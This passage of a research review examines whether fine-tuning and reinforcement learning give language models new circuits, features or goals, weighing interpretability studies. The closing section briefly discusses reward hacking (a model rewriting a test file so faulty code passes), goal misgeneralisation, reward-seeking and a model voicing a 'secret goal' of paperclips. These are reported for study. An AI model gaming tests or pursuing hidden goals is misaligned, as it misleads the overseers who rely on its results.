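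In experiments on fine-tuned models, removing a few weights or neurons could bring back the old behaviour. A simple classifier could still read the old answer from the model's activations, and a little further training on the original kind of data quickly revived the ability. Models trained on simple children's stories behaved similarly. If fine-tuning adds a wrapper that hides the old ability but leaves it intact, that would explain why a little further fine-tuning can undo safety training.

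Even if an old ability survives, training may still have added something new. A wrapper that only adds three is trivial, but the definition doesn't limit how much computation a wrapper can do. Jain and colleagues also studied fine-tuning at low learning rates, mostly where the model already had an ability relevant to the new task. Their results are weaker evidence about tasks for which the model has no such ability.

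### A bad habit traced through training

Language models often abandon a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one, for example by saying "I think the answer is B". People often blame post-training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested this explanation in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), using models whose developers had published versions from several stages of training.

Most of the base models already followed such cues in plain text. When the researchers presented the questions as a chat, several base models rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers that a cue could change. Comparing base and trained models in chat format therefore makes it look as if post-training created the tendency to follow cues.

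In three trained models, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs from a run without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer. Doing the same with eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's weights for the relevant heads into the trained model, which still followed cues about as often as before. So the difference between the base and trained models was not in the copied weights.

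Very little training was enough to bring out the habit of giving in to cues in chat format. A Llama base model trained on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, gave in at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Without any training, the base model gave in on 22% of the questions where a trained model gave in, and on 69% of them when eight ordinary dialogue turns came before the question.

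Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues took two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and swapped attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) between the versions from before and after that stage, in six middle layers. The swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

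The first control for one of the models failed because some random sets of layers had about the same effect. Those sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. A second round excluded such layers, and no random set changed the effect by as much as 30%. So reinforcement learning seems to have made the models use an existing circuit more strongly. These results are for multiple-choice questions, but the circuit played only a modest part when models wrote free-form answers.

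### Arithmetic that the base model did badly

Researchers who choose tasks that a base model already does fairly well are likely to find that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead used arithmetic tasks on which small open models initially scored low. On one task, continuing number sequences, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 15.7% to 91.5%.

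During fine-tuning, the components in the circuits stayed fairly stable, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting components.

Some of that difference may come from the counting method. If training replaces 10 of a head's 20 connections in the circuit, half of those connections have changed, but the head still counts as unchanged. Connections would therefore tend to look less stable than components even if training changed the mechanism only slightly.

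The circuits found before fine-tuning also reproduced most of the models' behaviour, even though the models usually gave wrong answers at that stage. A circuit can reproduce a model's wrong answers, so finding one in a base model doesn't show that the model had the ability.

Wang and colleagues also studied problems that combine two operations, such as (61 − 45) × 45. The pretrained model solved 0.9% of these, and fine-tuning with LoRA raised that to about 60%. They merged the circuits for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division, then compared the result with the circuit for the combined task:

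| Circuits compared | Shared among the top 100 connections | Shared among the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged circuit and combined task | 69 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 286 |

The combined task seems to use parts of both simpler circuits, but most of the 69 shared connections could be common to any two arithmetic tasks. A fairer control would compare the combined task's circuit with a merger of two unrelated circuits. The overlap also doesn't show how the result of the subtraction reaches the multiplication, which is the step a model must add if it can do each operation but not both in order.

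### How much overlap to expect by chance

The share of components that two circuits have in common depends heavily on how many components a researcher keeps. Suppose a model has 400 heads. Two unrelated tasks both rely most on the same 10 general-purpose heads, perhaps ones that keep track of word order, and the ranking of the other 390 is random for each task. If a researcher keeps the top $k$ heads for each task, with $k$ at least 10, the expected number in common is

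$$10+\frac{(k-10)^2}{390}$$

| Heads kept for each task | Expected number shared | Share reused | Share if all rankings were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 51% | 5% |
| 40 | 12.3 | 31% | 10% |
| 200 | 102.6 | 51% | 50% |

The same two tasks can thus appear to share all of their circuit or less than a third of it. The second and last rows both show 51% overlap, but the tasks share no method specific to them in either row. The overlap comes from general-purpose heads in the second row and is almost entirely due to chance in the last.

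*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on science questions. The starting model's circuit contained 297 heads, just over half of the total, so a large overlap with another circuit could arise by chance. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept about 68% of these heads in its own circuit, clearly more than the roughly 51% that a random circuit of the same size would have kept. The SFT model kept 52%, only slightly more than the roughly 46% expected by chance.

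The result is harder to interpret because reinforcement learning started from the SFT model. Either it restored many heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, or the search is unreliable. Running the search twice on the same model would show how much the circuits vary without any further training. The study also covers only one 3-billion-parameter model.

### Circuits that every task needs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows, using six tasks and five models, that beating a random set of components is still a weak test. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani estimated which 10% of components mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

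By this definition, the circuits were consistent. Typically, about 89% of the components that mattered for one example belonged to the task's circuit. When a component had to matter in every example to count as part of the circuit, the average share fell to 38.5%.

For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. But ablating a different task's circuit lowered it almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with the main search method and 5.4 with another. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the circuit is how the model does that particular task, because the components were mostly important for every task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

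Changing the search method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the main method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who used one method before training and the other afterwards would probably find a different circuit even if the model hadn't changed.

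When circuits were traced to individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, ablating a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit, so there was hardly a stable circuit to follow through training.

These doubts apply most strongly to studies that rely on overlap alone, including much of the work by Wang and colleagues. They apply less to the work of Merullo and colleagues and of Prakash and colleagues, because both groups looked only at attention heads, worked out what the heads did and checked what happened when they changed them. But they used only a few tasks and a few models, and the models were small by current standards.

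Claims that training has created new components need the same checks. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report that SFT and distillation add many lasting attention heads to a model's reasoning circuits, while GRPO adds a few that come and go. When they ablated some of the new heads in two distilled models, the smaller model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30, and the larger model's score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%.

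Ablating about ten of the heads that appeared in a different model during SFT brought its scores close to zero. But ablating heads from a trivia circuit had also reduced the smaller distilled model's scores to zero, so a collapse doesn't show that the heads are specific to reasoning. The search also compared the openings of answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the base model's usual openings, so some of the new heads may have more to do with the style of an answer than with solving the problem.

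### Few changed weights

A seemingly simpler way to tell whether training built something new is to count the weights it changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, defined broadly to include methods that learn from fixed sets of preferred answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed effectively the same, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

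The changed weights were spread across nearly all of the model's layers. Even 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million parameters, which leaves far more room for new mechanisms than the 13-parameter updates that also improved mathematics scores.

Later work suggests many of the weights only looked unchanged. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that at each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the stored 16-bit values stayed the same. An update generally has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight to change its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical step is about 0.000003, so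 changing the stored value would take roughly 26 steps in the same direction. Training software normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps accumulate.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a test suited to this format. Mukherjee and colleagues had ignored any change below 0.00001, a cutoff that can hide real changes to very small weights. In the new count, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate.

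Zhu and colleagues nevertheless think the sparsity reflects a real pattern, because reinforcement learning tends to visibly change the same weights. In one layer, five runs from the same starting model changed sets of weights that overlapped by about 0.58, versus roughly 0.43 expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning pointed in almost unrelated directions, and that more weights changed as training went on. The overlap and the unrelated directions can both be real, since two runs may change the same weights in different ways.

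Neither count shows whether the mechanism changed. Reordering the attention heads within a layer, along with their weights, would change most of the numbers in that layer without changing what the model computes. Conversely, Jain and colleagues restored a model's old behaviour by removing a few weights.

### Old parts with new connections

Suppose a model has one group of heads that reverses a string and another that shifts its letters, and training makes the second group read the output of the first. No component is new, but the model can now do both operations one after the other. The usual definition of a circuit includes connections as well as components, so this is a new circuit. It also does something that neither group did alone, which was the main reason for counting a combination of skills as new.

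Comparing circuits is difficult because connections in a language model aren't fixed. The text affects which positions an attention head takes information from, so two heads may work together on one prompt and not on another. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, dialogue turns activated a circuit without changing any weights. If a general prompt makes the base model connect the same two groups of heads, training has only changed when the model uses that connection.

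Patching between models could help when prompts fail. A researcher could copy the trained model's representation of the reversed string into the base model. If the base model then shifted the letters correctly, its second stage already worked and training only had to supply the input, much as GPT-2's mover heads could already use a better signal. If it did not, training may have changed the second stage too, or changed how the model represents strings.

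Researchers could try a similar test on the compressed step *nds* → *a*. If the trained model still applies its two old rules, it should represent the intermediate string *qs* before it produces *a*. Replacing that representation with one for a string that contracts to a different letter should then change the answer to that letter. If the model has stored the contraction as a single rule, there should be no representation of *qs* to replace. Even if the model still uses the old rules, it would have learned to pass *qs* from one to the other without writing it down.

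## Whether training adds new internal features

Researchers need to read a model's activations to find out whether it still represents *qs* when it writes *nds* → *a*. At each token and layer, the activations are a list of numbers (1,536 in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B), and a single number rarely means anything by itself. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one recognisable thing, such as a paragraph break, a false statement by the user or a persona (a character the model can play). If a trained model has features that its base model lacked, training may have taught it to represent something new, but it is hard to show that a feature is new.

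### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $f_j$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction $d_j$ and adds up the results to rebuild the activation, with a constant $b$:

$$h \approx b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

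The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers, but only a few dozen are active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

Two autoencoders trained separately on a base model and its trained version can't be compared entry by entry, because feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoids this by fitting one dictionary to both models as they read the same text. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature matters only in the trained model, its direction for the base model has no work to do, and its length should shrink to zero. A score compares the two lengths:

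$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

A feature that exists only in the base model scores 0, and one that exists only in the trained model scores 1. A feature whose directions are equally long in both models scores 0.5, and one whose base direction is half as long as its trained direction scores 0.75. A score near 1 suggests that training introduced the concept, but that reading may be wrong.

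### Old features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this reading is often wrong. The original crosscoder training method keeps few features active by penalizing each active feature in proportion to the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways.

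One way a crosscoder can mistake an existing feature for a new one is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to the trained model's activation and 0.4 units to the base model's, and the crosscoder minimises its squared error plus a penalty of 1 for each unit it writes. This total is lowest when the crosscoder writes half a unit less than the true amount, or nothing if that would be negative. It therefore writes 2.5 units for the trained model and nothing for the base model. The feature scores 1, although training only made it stronger.

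Latent decoupling can also make a single unchanged concept appear as one feature that training removed and another that it added. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has a direction for each model, or with two features that always activate together, one with a direction only for the base model and the other with a direction only for the trained model. The penalty is the same in both cases. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

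A feature that seems new may also exist in the base model. To check for this, researchers found the multiple of the feature's direction that best fitted the base model's activations and divided it by the multiple that best fitted the trained model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that the original method had labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

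A different training method, BatchTopK, did much better. It limits the number of active features but does not penalise length, so training does not push weak directions towards zero. The limit also discourages splitting one concept into two features, since the second would take up a place another feature could use. Most of the chat-only features BatchTopK found passed the test, and they are easy to recognise. One responds strongly to the question "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to particular grounds for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

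These features also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. Over whole responses, though, the part of the activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct mattered at least as much as everything in the dictionary.

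Even a feature that passes the test may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now activates in different places. For example, a base model may have a direction for fear that is active when it reads about a frightened character. If chat training makes that direction also active when a user asks the assistant about its own fears, only the chat model will activate it on that question. The crosscoder may then list it as exclusive to the chat model.

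### Imitation changes more features than reinforcement

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (GRPO). They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with each method. Most features were about equally strong in the base and trained models. But SFT led to many features that were nearly exclusive to the trained model and others that were nearly exclusive to the base model, while reinforcement learning led to few of either kind.

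The timing also differed. Shi and colleagues fitted a separate crosscoder at each fifth of the training run and listed the 50 features most distinctive of the trained model. Under SFT, many features on the first list stayed on the later ones, but under reinforcement learning the list kept changing until near the end. Some of that turnover may be noise, because small differences can reshuffle the top 50 when few features stand out. Some may also come from the numbering, since Shi and colleagues warn that feature numbers need not match between separately trained crosscoders.

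The models' behaviour fits the idea that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) disturbed them more than reinforcement learning did. Before training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It scored 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

It is less clear that the additional SFT features are new. Shi and colleagues used the original length penalty, which Minder and colleagues had faulted, so some of these features may be old ones that SFT made much stronger. The two runs also differed in more than the use of imitation or reward. The SFT solutions came from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, and SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high. The experiment is fairly good evidence that this SFT run changed the model's features more than this reinforcement learning run did.

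Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help a model trained on mathematics answer questions in other subjects. They took five sets of science, medical and general-knowledge questions and selected the questions that the reinforcement-trained model answered correctly and the base model did not. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five sets, which left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Switching these features off made the trained models miss between 14% and 46% of the selected questions. Setting them to a high fixed value in the base models made those models answer between 12.5% and 56% of the selected questions correctly.

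They conclude that the base models already had the knowledge and lacked a signal to use it. That conclusion is weakened by testing only questions the base model had answered wrongly, where a disturbance can raise the score but can't lower it. If the disturbance made the model choose at random among the remaining options, it would get a third of four-option questions right and a quarter of five-option ones. Half of the ten reported gains are no larger than that. These rates probably overstate the effect of luck, since a mild disturbance would leave many answers unchanged, and the largest gain is far above them. A fairer test would boost the same number of random features and score every question, including those the base model had answered correctly.

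The smaller base model may also have had trouble with the form of the questions. It scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing among five options. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its score to 50.5%, though mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it everyday knowledge.

### A fixed dictionary for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided some of the problems with crosscoders by training one ordinary autoencoder on activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, and only its strength can change. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the autoencoder's dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

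GRPO substantially changed about ten features, most of them near the model's output. The features it strengthened activate on arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the edges of blocks of mathematical notation. The ones it weakened activate on things such as the objects and units in a problem. Training mainly changed how the model laid out its working.

To see whether these features produced the gain in score, Du and colleagues added the strengthened directions to the base model's activations. They scored the answers with and without the requirement to mark the final answer in the format that training had rewarded:

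| Model | Correct and properly marked | Correct, format ignored | Properly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features matched reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning had done little to improve reasoning. With format ignored, training had raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. In one example, the base model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but was marked wrong because it left out the answer tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tags. The abstract's claim that steering recovers about 80% of the performance gain is therefore mostly about format.

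The first run had levelled off because its learning rate was falling towards zero. When Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy with format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. That gain can't come from answer tags alone, though it could still come from making existing skills more reliable.

They tested this possibility on another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After training, the model solved 29 school word problems that the base model got wrong when it took the most probable token each time. But the base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 samples, and 23.5% of its single samples were correct, so its successes were not rare. This is good evidence of elicitation for those problems, but the test didn't cover harder ones, or the problems that the first model began to solve after longer training.

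A few worked examples in the prompt could replace much of the training, at least on easy problems:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

The examples closed nearly the whole gap on GSM8K's school problems and a little over a third of the gap on MATH-500's competition problems.

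Du and colleagues also found a set of features that mattered for the arithmetic itself. These features were not new, since they were active in the base model's rare correct answers. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. But holding the arithmetic features at a chosen strength in the base model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain from training. These features stay active while the trained model writes but fade in the base model. Keeping them active artificially evidently did not reproduce the computation that normally sustains them.

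Du and colleagues could have missed a new feature. Their dictionary left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and they measured changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

### A base model with a guide

If reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses its existing skills, a base model should reason much better once something else decides when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Their "thinking models" are reasoning models such as those distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

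They first fitted a very small autoencoder to the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning, which sorted them into 5 to 15 kinds of behaviour, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a direction added to the base model's activations to make that behaviour more likely. They then ran both models together on each problem. If both predicted the same next token, the hybrid output that token. Otherwise, the autoencoder identified the appropriate behaviour from the thinking model's activations, and the hybrid output the token that the base model predicted when steered with the matching vector.

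Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and thinking models when the thinking models had been trained by reinforcement learning. When the thinking models had learned by SFT on another model's reasoning, the hybrids closed about 11%. The cleanest comparison uses three thinking models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. These are their results on MATH500:

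| Thinking model | Training | Base alone | Hybrid | Thinking model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

The vectors and their timing both mattered. In tests with two reinforcement-trained models, the hybrids closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the behaviour at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base models.

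Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while SFT on a stronger model's reasoning teaches new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning is well supported for many of the problems, but "know how to reason" is a generous description of the base model, because knowing when to check one's work is a large part of knowing how to reason. If a pupil solves a problem while a teacher tells her when to check a line and when to start again, she has shown that she can do the steps, but not that she can solve the problem by herself.

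The vectors may also carry some of what the thinking model learned, because Venhoff and colleagues trained them to make the base model predict the thinking model's next token wherever the two disagreed. A dozen vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, but a small addition can have a large effect. Morris and colleagues raised a model's score substantially by training just 13 numbers.

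The hybrids also did less well on harder problems. For the two largest reinforcement-trained models, they closed 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K, but only 49% to 60% on the two sets of competition problems. A few examples in the prompt might close some of the GSM8K gap. The remaining gap on harder problems could come from skills that reinforcement learning built, or from old skills that a dozen vectors describe too crudely.

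The same uncertainty affects the SFT result. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may fail for these models either because SFT created new ways of reasoning or because their method for finding vectors isn't good enough. Larger base models closed more of the gap to their SFT-trained versions than smaller ones did, which the researchers take as a sign that larger models already have more of the behaviours in the training examples.

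### A signal that the base model doesn't act on

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced one behaviour, backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The researchers had the base model read reasoning that the trained model had written. They averaged the base model's activations over a short stretch beginning about 13 tokens before each backtrack, where the reasoning changes course, then subtracted the average over the reasoning as a whole. The difference is a direction for whatever the base model represents shortly before a backtrack. When they added this direction to the trained model's activations, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The base model showed no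 such increase when they added the direction to its own activations, or when they added one computed from the trained model's activations.

The direction doesn't work by simply making the word "wait" more probable. Ward and colleagues compared it with the directions that the model uses to choose its next word and found no significant push towards words like "wait". They suggest that it represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently. It might be something like a sign of trouble in the working so far, since such trouble usually comes before a change of course.

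The directions from the two models were also similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 means identical. But many such directions would probably match, because one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other and both read the same text. The steering result is stronger evidence, but it comes from one pair of models, and the direction is only part of the explanation. It was often active when no backtracking followed, and the trained model sometimes backtracked without it. Adding random noise to the activations also made "wait" somewhat more common, though less than adding the direction did.

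### When the feature is old and its use is new

Ward and colleagues describe their result as the reuse of an old representation. Whether that counts as elicitation depends on which part of the model's computation changed. Earlier computation activates a feature, and later computation responds to it. Training can change either one without changing the feature's direction.

Pushing the feature in the base model helps distinguish these changes, as patching between models would for circuits. Du and colleagues' formatting features produce the new behaviour when pushed, and the steering vectors for Venhoff and colleagues' reinforcement-trained model pairs largely do too. In those cases, training mainly had to make existing features active at the right time. If the push works in the trained model but does nothing in the base model, training has probably built or greatly strengthened the response.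 In Llama, the signal that precedes backtracking was already in the base model, and training added the backtracking in response to it. This counts as creation if a new connection between two old circuits counts as a new circuit, even though training didn't need to add a feature.

A successful push is stronger evidence than a failed one, because a push can fail for several reasons. It may have the wrong strength or be in the wrong layer, or the behaviour may depend on several features together. A push can also fail when features have to stay active through a long calculation in which each step depends on the last, as Du and colleagues' arithmetic features do.

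Researchers can also easily find an old feature related to a new behaviour, because a model trained on trillions of words probably has features for most things that people write about, including doubt, error and changes of mind. As with circuits, a skill that reuses old features may or may not be new.

### Calling tools and playing tic-tac-toe

Two other studies from 2026 show that a model's behaviour can change substantially without clear evidence that it has learned a new concept. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. The paper's crosscoder reserves some features for each model. Amplifying one feature reserved for the trained model raised that model's rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts.

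The crosscoder's design prevents reserved features from having a direction in the other model, so the feature's exclusivity is not evidence that the base model lacked it. The feature activates on the formatting around tool calls, and amplifying it seems mainly to make the model more likely to call a tool. In one case, the model replied that the user's request was unclear, but with the feature amplified, it made up a request to split a list into chunks and called the right tool for that. Shportko and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning gave the model an ability the base model wholly lacked, and they did not test how well the base model could use tools with a better prompt.

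Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to list all 5,478 legal positions. After GRPO, the models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup. The original models did so in at most 8%, even when forced to answer in the required format. Simple classifiers applied to the largest model's activations perfectly identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after the model's training. They were less accurate at identifying strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, and the model's training did not change that accuracy.

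Training did change which information dominated the activations in the middle layers, making the stage of the game much more prominent. The model chose its move in later layers. When Nagar and Tan replaced activations near the output with those from a different position, the model switched to the best move for that other position in 66 of 100 cases. So the models played much better without any of the tested concepts becoming easier to read from their activations. As in Du and colleagues' study, the measurements came from the end of the prompt, so they would miss a concept that the model forms only while writing out its reasoning. Nagar and Tan also tested only a fixed list of concepts, and the models may have learned one that isn't on it.

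### Old and new patterns in monkeys

Neuroscientists have separated reuse from novelty more cleanly in experiments with brain–computer interfaces. Electrodes record neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, and a formula chosen by the experimenters turns their activity into the movement of a cursor. The neurons normally produce only a small range of the joint patterns that would be possible if each acted independently. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues changed the formula. According to the US health institute NICHD, the monkeys easily regained control if they could use patterns from the usual range in new ways, but had more difficulty if the formula required patterns outside it. Matthew Golub and colleagues then found that this quick learning reuses existing patterns, a result the Simons Foundation described in *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018). In 2019, Emily Oby and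 colleagues reported that new patterns can form with training over several days, whereas reassigning old patterns had taken only a few hundred attempts.

The experimenters could draw this distinction because they chose the formula, so they knew before training began whether the monkey's existing patterns would be enough. Nobody knows whether a language model's existing features will be enough when it starts reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the speed of learning alone can't show whether new ones form. In Du and colleagues' first run, about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, but accuracy with format ignored clearly improved only with 2,000 more steps. The model could have quickly reused old features and then slowly formed new ones, or its old skills could have gradually improved.

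A comparable experiment with a language model would use two tasks, one that the model can solve with its existing features and one that requires a feature it is known to lack. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark along these lines, with target features known by construction, to test whether reinforcement learning can create a new feature. Their September 2026 paper gives no results for the benchmark.

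## Whether reinforcement learning creates new goals

The criteria so far concern what a model can do, but training can also change what a model uses its abilities for. Before reinforcement learning, a model may know how to edit a test file but leave it alone. Afterwards, it may rewrite the file so that faulty code passes. The model hasn't learned a new skill, but it may have gained a goal, or training may have made it act regularly on a goal it could already pursue in some settings.

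### What counts as a goal

A goal here means what a system steers towards when its circumstances change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example from 2022. Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and the agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, both aims lead to the same behaviour. If someone moves the coin, an agent that steers towards coins goes after it, while one that steers to the right runs past it. Langosco and colleagues called this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

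A habit is less flexible than a goal. If a wall blocks the way, an agent with a habit of pressing the right-hand key keeps pressing it, while an agent with the goal of getting to the right looks for a way around it.

A model takes on a role's goals only while it plays that role. A base model continuing a villain's speech will plot as the villain until the story ends, but the next prompt may have it write as a nurse. Because the villain's goals depend on the prompt, they are not the model's in any lasting sense. How long a role's goals last is a matter of degree, though. If a model plays the same character in nearly every conversation, that character's goals matter to users as much as any goal the model could have apart from its roles.

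Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people wrongly assume a trained system must be trying to get reward. GRPO uses the reward only to update the weights, and the reward need never appear in the model's input. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) borrows Turner's example of a robot with a circuit that makes it reach for trash whenever trash is in the center of its view. Reward strengthened the circuit, but nothing in the circuit refers to reward. A language model can also come to aim at reward itself, because its training text describes graders and it can infer what they look for. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, and it is one of several possible results of training.

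Mallen and Shlegeris define a motive for X as a pattern in the model that favours actions it expects to lead to X. They admit that this definition fits any behaviour, since one can always describe a model as seeking whatever action it takes in each situation. A claim that a model has a goal is therefore informative only if it predicts what the model will do in untested situations.

### Where the earlier criteria strain

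Repeated sampling is a poor test for new goals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started a reply for the assistant Claude Opus 4 with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that Claude's training had encouraged this goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, so the model probably produced a secret goal that suited an AI character. A base model can also express almost any goal that people have written about. If a goal counts as old whenever the model could already produce text expressing it, hardly any training could create a new one.

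Pass@k also doesn't measure whether a model has a goal. One correct proof in 1,000 tries shows that a model can reach the proof, but one act of sabotage in 1,000 tries doesn't show that the model steers towards sabotage. To count as a goal, it must show in what the model usually does, even when the model's usual methods stop working. A program also can't check whether a goal is correct. It can confirm that code passes its tests, but not whether the model was trying to help the user, pass the tests or please whoever reads the results. Under the conditional analysis, ability depends on what a model would do if it tried, while a goal determines what it tries to do.

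Counting the bits of information needed to produce a goal is more useful, though it doesn't settle whether the goal is new. If pretraining had left a model with a million characters to choose from, picking one would take only about 20 bits. A goal that appears after very little training is therefore more likely to have been selected from those already learned. But a model that already has the concept of a grader might need no more information than that to start doing whatever the grader rewards, even if no character it had learned behaved that way. So needing few bits suggests that the model already had the relevant concepts, but not necessarily the goal.

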